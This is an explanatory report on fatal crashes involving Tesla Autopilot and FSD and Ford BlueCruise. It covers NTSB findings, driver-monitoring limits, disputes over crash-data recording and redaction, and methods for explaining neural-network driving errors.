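On 7 May 2016, a lorry turned left across US Highway 27A near Williston, into the path of a Tesla Model S on Autopilot. The car went under the trailer, which tore off the car's roof, and the 40-year-old driver died. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), the two drivers could have seen each other for up to 10.4 seconds. The Tesla's driver did not brake or steer. His last action was to set the cruise speed to 74 mph, 9 mph above the limit, almost two minutes before the impact.

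The NTSB concluded that the car's system "was not designed to, and did not, identify the truck". There is good evidence that this was a design limit. NHTSA surveyed a dozen manufacturers, and none reported that its automatic braking up to the 2016 model year was meant to respond to crossing traffic. On a test track, neither a Tesla nor a Mercedes responded effectively to a vehicle crossing its path.

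It is less clear why the sensors registered nothing. Autopilot could brake for an object it could not classify, as long as both the camera and the radar had detected it. The log contains no detection, so it doesn't show whether one sensor missed the trailer or both did. The images investigators recovered from the car's camera came from an earlier, unrelated event.

The NTSB concluded that the crash was probably caused by the lorry driver's failure to yield, combined with the inattention of the car driver, who relied too much on automation. It added that Autopilot's design had contributed by letting the car driver disengage for long periods and use it in ways that Tesla had warned against. NHTSA had meanwhile closed its own investigation, which covered 43,781 Teslas, without finding a defect. The two agencies' findings were compatible, because NHTSA found that the systems had worked as Tesla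 designed them, while the NTSB criticised the design.

The NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* describes a crash in Delray Beach that was close to a repeat of Williston. At 6:17 a.m. on 1 March 2019, a Tesla Model 3 hit a lorry that was crossing US Highway 441 from a farm's access road. The driver had switched Autopilot on about ten seconds earlier, and the car detected no hands on the wheel for roughly the last eight. Neither he nor the software braked. The NTSB again cited the lorry driver's failure to yield and the car driver's overreliance on automation. This time the contributing factors also included Tesla's failure to limit Autopilot to suitable conditions and NHTSA's failure to develop the method of checking such limits that the board had requested after Williston.

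### Why did a Tesla steer towards a barrier?

On 23 March 2018, a Tesla Model X on Autopilot was heading south on US Highway 101 in Mountain View, in the second lane from the left. The far-left lane was about to split off as an exit. The software steered the car left into the gore, the paved triangle between the diverging lanes, and the car hit the end of a concrete barrier at about 71 mph. The driver, Walter Huang, who was 38, died in hospital.

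Tesla said Huang had about five seconds and 150 metres of clear view of the barrier, according to a statement quoted in The Truth About Cars' *NTSB* (2020). Tesla also said the car had warned him several times earlier in the drive to hold the wheel and had not detected his hands in the last six seconds. The NTSB removed Tesla as a party to the investigation in April 2018.

The NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020) concludes that the crash probably happened because Autopilot steered the car into the gore "due to system limitations" and the driver, Huang, did not respond. The board attributed his lack of response to distraction, probably by a phone game, and to overreliance on Autopilot. It found that the car's ineffective monitoring of the driver contributed to the crash.

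In a separate, more specific finding, the NTSB attributed the steering to "limitations of the Tesla Autopilot vision system's processing software", which had failed to keep accurately to the lane, as quoted in The Nation Thailand's *Deadly Tesla crash tied to technology and human failures, NTSB says*. This places the failure in the software that estimates the lane's position from camera images, not in the steering hardware.

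But neither wording identifies which painted lines the software treated as the edges of the lane, or why. "Limitations" could describe any mistake this software could make, so it doesn't help an engineer predict at which other exits the car would leave its lane, as an explanation should.

A faded lane marking may help explain the crash. It appears in a photograph in the NTSB's report, taken during a drive through the site after the crash, and road crews later added chevrons to the gore. A system that steers by painted lines might follow the wrong line where the right one has worn away. If that happened here, it would establish what the software detected, but not why it followed one line rather than the other.

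The car's other actions are easier to explain. Tesla had not designed its collision avoidance to detect a crash attenuator, the crushable cushion in front of a barrier. The car detected nothing ahead, so it sped up towards the cruise speed Huang had set, according to findings quoted in Computing's *Tesla in fatal 2018 crash didn't even brake, finds official report*.

The attenuator was also not working. Insurance Journal reported that a Toyota Prius had hit it at more than 75 mph eleven days earlier, and that the Prius driver survived without major injuries. Nobody had repaired the attenuator before Huang's crash, and the NTSB concluded that he would probably have survived if it had been repaired.

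### Stationary cars at night

Ford's BlueCruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on approved motorways while a camera checks that they are watching the road. In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es in this hands-free mode hit stationary cars at night, eight days apart. One struck a Honda that had stopped in the centre lane of Interstate 10 in San Antonio, killing the Honda's driver. The other struck a Hyundai on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia, where the Hyundai's driver had stopped to help the driver of a broken-down Toyota. The Hyundai and Toyota drivers both died.

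The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes a design rule that explains much of what the cars did. Above 65 mph, BlueCruise's cruise control does not slow down for a vehicle that the sensors have never detected moving. Ford told investigators that at long range the sensors can mistake signs and overpasses for stopped cars, and that braking suddenly for no reason endangers the traffic behind. The owner's manual does not mention the 65 mph cut-off.

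That left automatic emergency braking, which works separately from the cruise control. It acts only if the combined camera and radar data reach the highest level on a confidence scale from 0 to 5.

In Philadelphia, the car logged the last two seconds before impact. At first, the software was tracking another car, which had just swerved around the stopped ones. From 1.6 to 0.6 seconds before impact, it registered no vehicle ahead. At 0.4 seconds, it registered a stationary vehicle 15 metres away, with a confidence of zero, and it requested a collision warning only in the last 0.2 seconds. Yet a low-resolution image from the car's forward camera, taken one second before impact, shows the Hyundai about 100 feet ahead.

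Ford gave only a general explanation for why the software did not register a car that is visible in the image. It said it would not expect current camera-and-radar systems to be confident enough to brake for a stationary car at high speed in the dark. The NTSB agreed that the situation was probably beyond the system's capabilities, but it did not test this. It relied on the main rating programmes, which had tested such braking against a stopped car only at speeds up to about 50 mph. So nobody had shown that the system would work at 70 mph, but this does not explain why the confidence was zero.

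Even less is known about the San Antonio crash. The module that should have stored the same data recorded nothing about the crash, possibly because it lost power. Other records show that the car never requested emergency braking, but they don't show whether its sensors detected the Honda.

The Honda would have been in view for about 12 seconds and the Hyundai for about five, or nearly eight at the work zone's 45 mph limit, though the swerving car may have hidden the Hyundai for part of that time. The NTSB listed the drivers' failure to respond first in both probable causes. In San Antonio, it attributed the driver's failure to distraction, probably by the navigation system, and overreliance on BlueCruise. Contributing factors were the system's inability to detect and respond to the Honda, and the Honda's position in the road, where its driver may have stopped because he was heavily drunk.

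The NTSB attributed the Philadelphia crash to the driver's impairment from alcohol, possibly worsened by cannabis, along with probable phone use and overreliance on BlueCruise. The driver's speed and Ford's failure to integrate its speed-limiting feature properly with BlueCruise also contributed.

### How a driver stops watching

Automation complacency can develop through ordinary experience. A driver looks away for a moment and nothing happens, because the system keeps the car in its lane. Each uneventful trip makes looking away seem safer, so the glances get longer. The driver also gets almost no practice at spotting failures.

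People are more likely to miss hazards when hazards are rare, even if they are looking for them. In a laboratory experiment by Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022), which the NTSB cites, people briefly viewed road scenes and looked for sudden, obvious hazards. When only 1 percent of the scenes contained one, they missed 57 percent of the hazards.

A driver who looks back at the road also needs time to take in what is happening there. Horrey and Wickens (2007) found in a driving simulator that people took an average of 2 seconds to respond to a hazard after looking inside the car for more than 1.6 seconds, compared with 1.5 seconds after glances of less than 1.1 seconds. At 75 mph, a car travels about 55 feet in that extra half-second.

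Carmakers try to counter this by checking whether the driver is paying attention. In 2016, Autopilot measured torque, the twisting force on the steering wheel, and the weight of a driver's hands was enough to register. On the trip that ended in the Williston crash, Autopilot was on for 37 minutes and detected the driver's hands for 25 seconds, about 1 percent of the time. It displayed a warning seven times, and six of those warnings progressed to a chime, but none reached the second, louder chime. At one point it went nearly six minutes without detecting his hands.

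Torque is a poor measure of attention because driving is mainly a visual task. A driver can hold the wheel while reading a phone, or watch the road closely with both hands off the wheel. The 25 seconds of detected torque show how little Autopilot required of the Williston driver, but they don't prove that he was looking elsewhere for the rest of the trip. The NTSB could not determine why he was inattentive.

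### What a camera can detect

BlueCruise uses a camera on the steering column to track the driver's eyes and head. If the driver looks away from the road for five straight seconds, the car gives a warning, and if the driver still doesn't look up, it eventually brakes. But looking at the road for 0.2 seconds resets the timer. A driver could therefore look away for just under five seconds, glance up for 0.2 seconds and repeat this indefinitely, watching the road about 4 percent of the time.

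The San Antonio driver received warnings 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash. In the last five seconds, he glanced at the road three times, for about one second in total, and spent most of the remaining time looking at the central screen. The system classed him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence.

In the Philadelphia crash, the driver's eyes pointed towards the windscreen throughout the last five seconds before impact, and Ford's driver-monitoring system classed her as attentive with high confidence. A picture it took two seconds before impact shows her holding what looks like a phone near the top of the steering wheel. The system could detect which way she was looking, but not whether she was looking at the road or at something in front of it. Ford had not designed it to detect impairment either. The NTSB estimated her blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 g/dL, about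 twice the level at which Pennsylvania presumes a driver to be impaired.

Some of these weaknesses are easier to fix than others. Ford could catch repeated short glances by adding up the time a driver spends looking away over a longer period. Distinguishing a driver who is looking at the road from one who is looking at a phone in front of it requires better perception. There might be no camera that can detect when a driver is staring at the road but thinking about something else.

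### The driver's duty and foreseeable misuse

The manufacturers' case is that drivers were supposed to supervise the car and didn't. Tesla told owners in its manual to keep their hands on the wheel at all times and to use Autopilot's steering only on highways and limited-access roads. Ford told its owners in the manual that they were responsible for watching the road. The cars gave warnings, and under SAE's definition of Level 2, the human supervises. The Philadelphia driver was drunk and driving 27 mph over the limit, which would be dangerous in any car. Ford can also argue that a car that braked for every doubtful radar signal would cause other crashes.

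The NTSB accepts that the driver has a duty to watch, and it named the driver's inattention or lack of response in all five probable causes. But it argues that manufacturers should design against misuse they can foresee, because people are poor at passive supervision and warnings don't change that. Christopher Hart, a board member, wrote in a statement attached to the Williston report that very few owners read the manual. He added that the road at Williston was arguably a highway, so even a driver who had read the manual might have thought Autopilot suitable there. He also thought the name "Autopilot" could make people believe they didn't need to pay attention.

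At Williston, the evidence favours the NTSB, because Tesla already had the means to prevent the misuse. Autopilot used GPS and map data to classify roads and allowed higher speeds on some than on others. Tesla could have used the same data to make Autopilot unavailable on roads with crossing traffic.

Restricting driver-assistance systems to motorways would not have prevented the crashes at Mountain View, San Antonio or Philadelphia, which all happened on motorways. Ford's BlueCruise system already limited hands-free driving to approved roads and monitored the driver's eyes. These were broadly the safeguards that the NTSB had in 2017 asked Tesla and five other carmakers to adopt. But Ford allowed hands-free driving at up to 80 mph, even though the cruise control did not respond to stationary vehicles when the car was travelling above 65 mph. The NTSB (2026) also criticised Ford for letting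 drivers switch off automatic emergency braking while using BlueCruise, though neither the San Antonio driver nor the Philadelphia driver had done so.

Ford could foresee that some drivers would look away at 70 mph, and it had decided that the cruise control would not slow for a stopped car at that speed. The drivers were still at fault, but their inattention was dangerous partly because of that decision. The NTSB has since asked the US Department of Transportation for guidelines that would tie a system's maximum speed to what it can handle.

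### What became of the recommendations

Tesla changed Autopilot in September 2016, a year before the NTSB issued its Williston recommendations. At speeds above 45 mph, the first warning now came after two or three minutes with no hands on the wheel, rather than up to five. After three warnings, the steering feature became unavailable for an hour or until the driver restarted the car. A United Nations rule for Europe, adopted around the same time, required a warning after 15 seconds.

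Tesla's update did not limit Autopilot to particular roads, a restriction the NTSB later recommended in 2017. In February 2020, NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt said that the five other carmakers that received the recommendations had replied, but Tesla had not. The board found that Tesla still did not restrict where drivers could use the system.

After the Mountain View crash, the NTSB issued nine new recommendations to NHTSA, Apple and others, the trade magazine ISHN reported. The NTSB asked NHTSA to evaluate whether foreseeable misuse of Autopilot posed an unreasonable risk. It also asked the agency to include roadside hardware and crossing vehicles in its crash-avoidance tests, and NHTSA (2020) addressed that request in a letter that June.

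In 2024, NHTSA adopted a standard that requires automatic emergency braking on new light vehicles, in most cases from September 2029. Cars will have to avoid hitting a stopped vehicle at up to 62 mph, including at night, and at least start braking at up to 90 mph. The NTSB calculated that such braking could have reduced the San Antonio impact from 74 mph to about 39. But the standard tests only for pedestrians and vehicles ahead in the same lane, so a car could pass the tests and still not brake for a crossing lorry or a barrier.

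NHTSA has done less about partial automation. It turned down the Williston request to check carmakers' limits on use. By March 2026, it had not required cars to record partial-automation data or set a performance standard for driver monitoring. NHTSA also missed a November 2024 deadline, set by Congress, for a rule requiring new cars to have technology against impaired driving. The NTSB had rated NHTSA's response on that subject unacceptable in 2023, and it repeated the recommendation in 2026.

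In 2026, the NTSB recommended that Ford detect repeated short distractions and phones held in the driver's line of sight, require emergency braking to be on while BlueCruise is in use, and curb speeding. The recommendations apply only to new vehicles, and Ford does not appear to have replied publicly. WardsAuto reported that NHTSA's defects office has also opened an investigation into BlueCruise. That investigation could lead to a recall of cars already on the road.

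## Who holds the crash data, and what happens when it is missing or secret?

NTSB investigators learned most of what they know about the BlueCruise crashes from data that Ford chose to record and later decoded for them. No US rule required the company to record how its driver assistance system behaved. The NTSB wrote that without Ford's help, neither its staff nor the police could even have established that BlueCruise was on. An investigation can therefore stall before anyone asks why the software acted as it did, because the data is missing or the company keeps it secret.

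### What a car records

Nearly every new car has an event data recorder, usually in the module that controls the airbags. When the module detects a crash, it saves the car's speed, pedal use and similar readings from the previous few seconds. Federal rules don't require recorders, but NHTSA estimates that 99.5 percent of 2021 models had one, and those recorders must meet a federal standard. Police can often read the data themselves, as they did in San Antonio. Under the Driver Privacy Act of 2015, the data belongs to the car's owner or lessee, and others generally need consent or a court order to get it. Federal crash investigators don't.

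In 2024, NHTSA lengthened the period these recorders must cover from 5 seconds to 20, but it did not require them to store anything about automation. To find out whether a human or software was steering, an investigator has to look in the car's other computers or on the manufacturer's servers. The two Fords show how scattered this evidence can be.

| Where the data was | What it could include | Period covered | Who retrieved it |
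|---|---|---|---|
| Event data recorder | Speed, pedals, steering, seat belt | 5 seconds before impact | Police, in San Antonio |
| Driver-monitoring module | Direction of the driver's gaze; one picture of the driver | 5 seconds before impact and 1 second after | Ford, with a special tool from its supplier |
| BlueCruise module | What the camera and radar detected; warnings and braking requests; images of the road | 2 seconds before impact, with images for 3 seconds after | Ford |
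| Ford's servers | Speed, driving mode, alerts to the driver | Parts of some trips | Ford |

The BlueCruise module recorded nothing in the San Antonio crash, and the NTSB never found out why. Ford suggested that the module had lost power, but police footage casts doubt on this because it shows the car's hazard lights flashing after the crash. The continuous data on Ford's servers stopped five and a half minutes before the impact.

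In Philadelphia, the module worked, but it saved only two seconds of data from before the impact. That limited what investigators could learn about how the car ahead had moved, including whether it had pulled out of the lane and revealed the stopped cars. The module also recorded that the software requested a collision warning, but not whether the driver received one.

California is stricter about cars with an automated driving system (ADS). Its Vehicle Code requires them to save sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision, and the data must be kept for at least three years.

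### What companies must report

NHTSA collects crash reports under its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which has been in force since 16 June 2025. The order covers crashes on public roads in which driver assistance or an automated driving system (ADS) was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended.

A company must report such a crash within five days of learning that someone was killed or sent to hospital, an airbag went off, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user was hit. If the car had an ADS, the company must also report a tow-away within five days and most lesser crashes monthly. Tow-aways involving driver assistance also had to be reported until NHTSA dropped that requirement in the amendment. A company that fails to report properly can be fined up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million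 for a related series of violations.

The 30-second window catches crashes in which the software disengaged, or the driver took over, just before impact. But a system listed as "engaged" may therefore not have been driving when the car crashed. The definition also includes cases in which the driver tried to switch the system on and the car blocked the attempt.

A company has to report a crash only once it has notice of it. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash from an online forum nearly two weeks later, and of the Philadelphia crash about a month later, when the NTSB contacted it. Its cars sent data to its servers, but the data did not show whether an airbag had gone off. Consumer Reports (2026), a consumer organisation, wants NHTSA to require companies to find and report their cars' crashes if they are technically able to monitor the cars.

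Tesla monitors its cars much more closely than other carmakers do. It filed 2,439 reports on driver assistance crashes between July 2021 and December 2025, about 85 percent of the total, while nine carmakers filed fewer than ten each. In 83 percent of Tesla's reports, the company learned of the crash from data the car transmitted. The NTSB therefore concluded that the database probably misses many crashes in other makes. Ranking carmakers by number of reports would penalise Tesla for being the best at detecting crashes.

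Tesla's reporting has gaps too. Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal pointed out in a letter to NHTSA that a severe crash can destroy the equipment that transmits the data (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). By September 2025, NHTSA had opened an audit because Tesla had submitted numerous reports several months or more after the crashes (NHTSA, *Information Request ID AQ25002-01*, 2025). Tesla asked the agency to keep marked parts of its first reply confidential (Tesla, *Request for Confidential Treatment*, 2025).

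NHTSA publishes the crash reports, but lets companies claim that three fields are confidential business information: the software version, whether the car was within its operational design domain, and the narrative of the crash. In the narrative, a company must put brackets around the words it wants to hide. NHTSA tells companies to keep these claims narrow, and it can reject them.

Tesla hides all three fields in nearly every report, according to *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, an ongoing investigation by Electrek, a news site that covers electric cars. Electrek found that Tesla had blacked out 99.9 percent of its narratives, while GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota had blacked out almost none.

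### Katy: the data contradicted the driver

On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 sped along a residential street in Katy, Texas, continued straight where the street ended and crashed into a house. The crash killed Martha Avila, 76, who was inside. The driver, Michael Butler, had been using FSD (Supervised), Tesla's driver assistance system. He told police he had passed out while using Autopilot, according to The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home*.

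Butler had pressed the accelerator all the way down, which overrode FSD, and the car was travelling at more than 70 mph in a 30 mph zone, according to the NTSB's preliminary July report, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026). The car's data did not support the idea that the software had sped up by itself. Tesla had already made much the same information public. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that within four days of the crash, Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, wrote on X that the car had reached 73 mph and that the driver was still pressing the pedal after the impact. Prosecutors charged Butler with manslaughter on 1 July.

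Covering Katy, a local news site, called the NTSB's findings independent corroboration of Tesla's account. They may be, since event data recorders store pedal positions and investigators can often read the recorders without the manufacturer's help. But Tesla is a party to the investigation, and the NTSB did not say in its preliminary report who decoded the data.

The pedal reading also leaves part of Butler's account open, because it shows that he was pressing the accelerator but not whether he was conscious. An unconscious driver's foot can hold a pedal down. The NTSB had not yet determined the probable cause, so The Next Web went too far in writing that the agency had blamed the driver and not FSD. NHTSA's separate investigation of the crash is one of 46 special investigations the agency has opened in the past decade into crashes involving Tesla's driver assistance, according to the Associated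 Press' *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026).

Under NHTSA's definition, FSD was "engaged" at Katy because it was on at some point in the 30 seconds before the crash. If the narrative were blacked out, someone who saw only that field could easily conclude that the software had driven into the house. Secrecy can therefore make a driver assistance system look worse or better than it is.

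### Teslas that stopped on the motorway

In October 2025, two drivers died in Teslas that were stationary in live motorway lanes. Electrek uncovered both cases, and *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) summarises them.

The first crash was in Seminole County, Florida, at about 9:25 p.m. on 6 October. A 2020 Model 3 had stopped in the centre lane of Interstate 4, where a lorry hit it and pushed it into another lorry. The second was in Mesa, Arizona, just after 3 a.m. on 31 October, when a Ford pickup hit the back of another 2020 Model 3 that had stopped on the Loop 202 motorway. In both reports to NHTSA, Tesla gave the car's speed as 0 mph and listed driver assistance as "verified engaged". Tesla blacked out the narrative, the software version and the field on the operational design domain.

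The public record leaves several explanations open. The software may have braked for something that wasn't there. It may have stopped the car because the driver was not responding to warnings, as some driver assistance systems are designed to do. The driver may have braked, or the car may have broken down. "Engaged" does not rule out any of these because of the 30-second window. Florida troopers could not explain why the first car had stopped. In the Mesa case, Tesla told NHTSA that it had video, which might well settle the question.

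If the software did stop these cars, investigators would want to know whether it was designed to. A rule that stops a car in its lane when the driver is unresponsive may prevent some crashes and cause others, and engineers could change it. A false detection by a trained model would be harder to explain. Tesla and NHTSA may already know which happened.

Electrek found these cases by matching the few fields that Tesla leaves visible to local news coverage. It converts the time in Tesla's report to local time, compares it with the time police gave, and checks that the town, type of car and fatal outcome match. It also checks that no other crash that month fits. By 15 October 2026, it had matched nine fatal crashes. The press had covered each as an ordinary accident.

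In Clute, Texas, Steven Alvarez, 23, died after his Tesla left the road and hit a park pool. Police thought he might have had a medical emergency. Tesla's report gives a speed of 104 mph, which was not previously public. In Batavia, Illinois, a Tesla turning left at a junction struck a pickup, killing Maggie Espinosa, a passenger in the Tesla. Electrek infers from the turn that the car was using FSD and not Autopilot. This is a reasonable guess, but checking it would require the version field, which is hidden.

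The ninth match gives some reason to trust the method. A Tesla Model Y had crossed the median of Route 55 in Vineland, New Jersey, and killed Phillip Eastman, 68, who was driving the other way. Electrek saw the crash in the news and flagged it as missing from NHTSA's data before a matching report appeared in the next release. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) reported the match in October. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) described further cases from the same kind of records.

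Electrek is openly critical of Tesla, and its list shows that driver assistance was on shortly before these crashes, not that it caused them. Police said the Tesla driver in Vineland "lost control". The driver may have lost control after taking over from the software, or the software may have left the lane by itself. Tesla's narrative might show which happened, but only the company and NHTSA can read it.

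### Benavides v. Tesla: the data that turned up

A lawsuit can force the disclosure of evidence withheld from the public database. In April 2019, a Tesla Model S using Autopilot, a driver assistance system, ran through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The driver was reaching for a phone he had dropped. Angulo and Benavides's family sued Tesla, alleging among other things that the car failed to warn the driver about the couple ahead.

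To test that claim, their lawyers needed the data the Autopilot computer had saved at the time of the crash. Tesla said it did not have the data. The lawyers turned to a hacker known online as greentheonly, who had spent years taking Autopilot computers apart and copying their contents. He told The Washington Post, in an article carried by The Spokesman-Review, that to any reasonable person "it was obvious the data was there". He found it on a chip from the car. Tesla later acknowledged in court that a copy had been on its own servers, but denied deliberately hiding it.

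In August 2025, after a three-week trial in Miami, the jury found Tesla one-third responsible. It ordered the company to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom denied Tesla's request to overturn the verdict or order a new trial.

Tesla had argued in the Miami case that the driver overrode Autopilot's speed control by pressing the accelerator, as the driver in the Katy crash also had. The argument did not clear the company. Pedal data can establish who was controlling the speed, but jurors may still decide that the car should have warned the driver or should not have let him use Autopilot on that road.

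The case also shows that the phrase "no data" can be misleading. It can mean that the car never recorded anything, as with the BlueCruise module in San Antonio, or that nobody has looked in the right place. The plaintiffs found out which was true because they had the car's computer, an expert who could read it and a court that could compel answers. Most families have none of these, and police who investigate an ordinary crash may not know such data exists.

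### Should crash narratives be secret?

Tesla's main argument for secrecy is commercial. When The Washington Post sued NHTSA under the Freedom of Information Act to obtain the hidden fields, Tesla told the court that competitors could use them to "assess the efficacy" of its hardware and software, which could harm it financially, The Drive reported. The argument is somewhat persuasive, because a rival that knew the software version in thousands of crashes could work out which of Tesla's updates had gone well.

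The Post's lawyers replied that the version can hardly be secret when drivers can read it on their dashboards. According to a summary by thenote.app, Tesla answered that drivers who share this information with the company expect it to stay private. But one driver's dashboard does not show how often each version crashes. A competitor would want to know that, and safety researchers want to know it so they can check whether an update fixed a fault.

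A federal judge largely agreed with Tesla in 2026. Mealey's' *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (2026) reports that the judge allowed NHTSA to withhold the versions and narratives because releasing them would cause competitive harm. But the judge found that NHTSA had not shown such harm for the field on the operational design domain, which would show whether Tesla considered a car to be on a road its system was designed for.

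In an earlier case, a request for Tesla data failed partly because the company customarily kept the information private and NHTSA had promised to do the same, according to the Justice Department's *Greenspan v. DOT* (2025). Under the legal exemption for commercial secrets, judges do not have to weigh a company's losses against the information's value to the public. These rulings on what NHTSA may withhold therefore do not settle what it should publish.

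Privacy is a better reason for hiding a name or address than for hiding a whole narrative. PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Wants More Data on Robotaxi Crashes* explains that NHTSA already removes personal information from the reports separately. After a fatal crash, local news often reports the victim's name and the place anyway.

Companies can also object that published crash data invites misleading comparisons. NHTSA warns that it has not adjusted the figures for the distance each company's cars travel or the roads they use. But the crash counts are already public, and hiding the narratives does not make those counts less misleading. Markey and Blumenthal want NHTSA to add the missing data, including the miles driven and the number of vehicles. They also asked why the agency lets Tesla redact its reports so heavily when it has the power to refuse.

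Consumer Reports accepts that some technical details may be trade secrets, but argues that the details of a crash on a public road should "rarely, if ever, be considered confidential". Electrek says Tesla discloses crash information selectively, publishing speed and pedal data from the Katy crash, where the facts favoured the company, while keeping the narratives of other fatal crashes secret.

Tesla could fairly answer that a pedal reading reveals nothing about how its software works, but by that reasoning it could also publish the same readings for the two cars that stopped on the motorway. NHTSA's instructions already suggest a compromise, in which a company openly describes what the car and driver did and brackets only the technical details as confidential. The agency could also replace each version's name with a code, so that researchers could group crashes by version without learning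 what Tesla calls it. A determined competitor might break the code, so this would reduce the commercial risk but not remove it.

These redactions keep information from the public but not from NHTSA, which can read every narrative and ask for more. In December 2025, Tesla sent the agency data on 22 reported incidents and asked it to keep the marked parts confidential. Cruise, a robotaxi company, instead kept regulators uninformed in 2023, when it failed to tell them its car had dragged a pedestrian, who survived. Still, because of the redactions, outsiders cannot check whether NHTSA has missed a pattern or reacted too slowly. European drivers face a similar problem because RDW, the Dutch authority, has kept its safety review of FSD (Supervised) secret at Tesla's request.

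### Who must record what

After the Williston crash, the NTSB asked the US Department of Transportation in 2017 to define the data that investigators need about automated control systems. It also asked NHTSA to make carmakers record that data and report it in a standard format. NHTSA eventually planned a first step towards new recording rules, but dropped the plan in 2025. In March 2026, the NTSB closed all three requests, marking the response to each as "unacceptable action".

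It replaced them with two narrower ones. The NTSB (2026) asked NHTSA to require new cars capable of Level 2 driving to notify their manufacturer of any crash that the Standing General Order covers. It also asked for event data recorders in these cars to store, at a minimum, whether the driver assistance system was available and on, whether it failed to switch on when requested, what alerts it gave the driver and whether any part of it had a fault.

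The European Union already has a similar requirement, which has applied to new passenger models since July 2022 and to all new passenger cars since July 2024. According to the NTSB, these cars' recorders must store the status of all safety and accident-avoidance systems for the 30 seconds before a crash. The rule does not name partial automation, but the NTSB reasons that it covers the functions that make up such a system, including adaptive cruise control and automatic steering.

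In the United States, the first of the NTSB's two proposals would have alerted Ford to both BlueCruise crashes immediately. The second would help with cases like the two stationary Teslas, since police could see whether the car had been warning an unresponsive driver. But the minimum list does not include what the sensors detected or how the software classified it, so investigators would still depend on what the manufacturer had chosen to record about those. A car that fails to recognise a stopped vehicle may log no fault, because every component is working as intended.

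## Can anyone explain why a trained driving model made a mistake?

Suppose a car had saved every camera frame and every radar and lidar reading from before a crash, along with an exact copy of the trained model it was running. An engineer could feed the same frame into the model, get the same wrong label each time and follow the calculation that produced it. The model, a neural network, multiplies its inputs by stored numbers called weights, adds up the results, passes the sums through a simple function and repeats this over many layers until it has a score for each label. It then outputs the label with the highest score.

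Engineers can inspect every weight and calculation in a trained network without being able to explain its mistake. For example, a network might give a woman pushing a bicycle a score of 0.48 for "vehicle" and 0.41 for "pedestrian". Millions of weights would contribute to both scores, most of them very slightly, and nobody chose any of them to represent wheels or legs. An engineer could describe the error completely by listing every multiplication and still not know whether the network would repeat it if the woman wore a lighter coat. A useful explanation has to be far shorter than the calculation and let engineers predict what the network will do in other scenes.

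### Replaying the crash and changing the scene

Engineers usually start by replaying the recorded sensor data through the software, as Uber did after the Tempe crash. Running the software version from the crash first shows whether the replay reproduces the error. It may not, because small differences in timing can change which sensor readings the software combines. Engineers can then run a newer version and compare the results.

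A replay of a crash recording is accurate only until the new software acts differently from the original. If the new version brakes two seconds before the impact, the next camera frames should show the street from further back, but the recording still shows it from the original position. Engineers have to simulate the scene from that point on. A good result also doesn't show which software change produced it, which was also true of Uber's replay.

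A more informative method is to change one thing in the scene and run the software again. If the software didn't label a woman pushing a bicycle as a pedestrian, engineers could digitally erase the bicycle from the frames. If the label then changes to "pedestrian", the bicycle affected the label. They could then put the bicycle back and try making the street brighter or giving the woman a different coat.

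But erasing an object can leave a smudge or an impossible shadow, and the network may respond to that. Networks can also react to changes that people would hardly notice. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025), a survey of driving software, describes subtle alterations that make a network read a stop sign as a speed limit sign. Ideally, engineers would prove that no small change to the input could alter the output. For the systems in the survey, an exact proof is NP-hard, meaning the computing time can grow extremely fast with the size of the problem, so researchers use approximations.

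Changing one thing at a time also misses overlapping causes. If the bicycle and the poor light were each enough to cause the error, removing only one would not prevent the error, and an engineer might wrongly rule out both.

A heat map colours each pixel of an image by its influence on the network's output. In one common version, a program calculates how much the score for a label would change if each pixel changed slightly. If a car failed to brake for a white lorry and the map highlighted the line between trailer and sky, engineers might suspect that the network had not distinguished the two. However, the map shows only where the network was sensitive, not how it classified the object, so a bright patch over a cyclist could appear whether the network recognised him or mistook him for a signpost.

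Some heat maps reveal little about the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers, layer by layer. The maps from some popular methods hardly changed, so they could not have shown what the network had learned.

Engineers can also search the training data for scenes like the one in the crash. They may find, say, 200,000 pedestrians but only 40 pushing bicycles at night, which makes the gap a plausible cause. To test this, they add more such scenes, retrain the network and test it on the crash scene again. If the error disappears, that is fairly good evidence that the gap caused it. But retraining changes weights throughout the network, so the improvement may have another cause, and new errors may appear elsewhere. Rarity is also a weak explanation by itself, because networks handle many rare scenes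 correctly.

A driving model can learn the wrong lesson even from data with plenty of examples. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a network that learns to drive by copying people, using video in which a brake light on the dashboard is visible. The light comes on whenever the driver brakes, so the network can learn to brake when the light is on. This rule fits the training data almost perfectly but is useless on the road. Searching the data for missing scenes would not reveal the problem, and outsiders can rarely do such a search because the company holds the data.

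### Which objects caused the crash?

*Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues, October 2026) proposed a way to deal with overlapping causes. It separated two questions that engineers often treat as one: what is enough to make a failure happen again, and what would have to change to prevent it.

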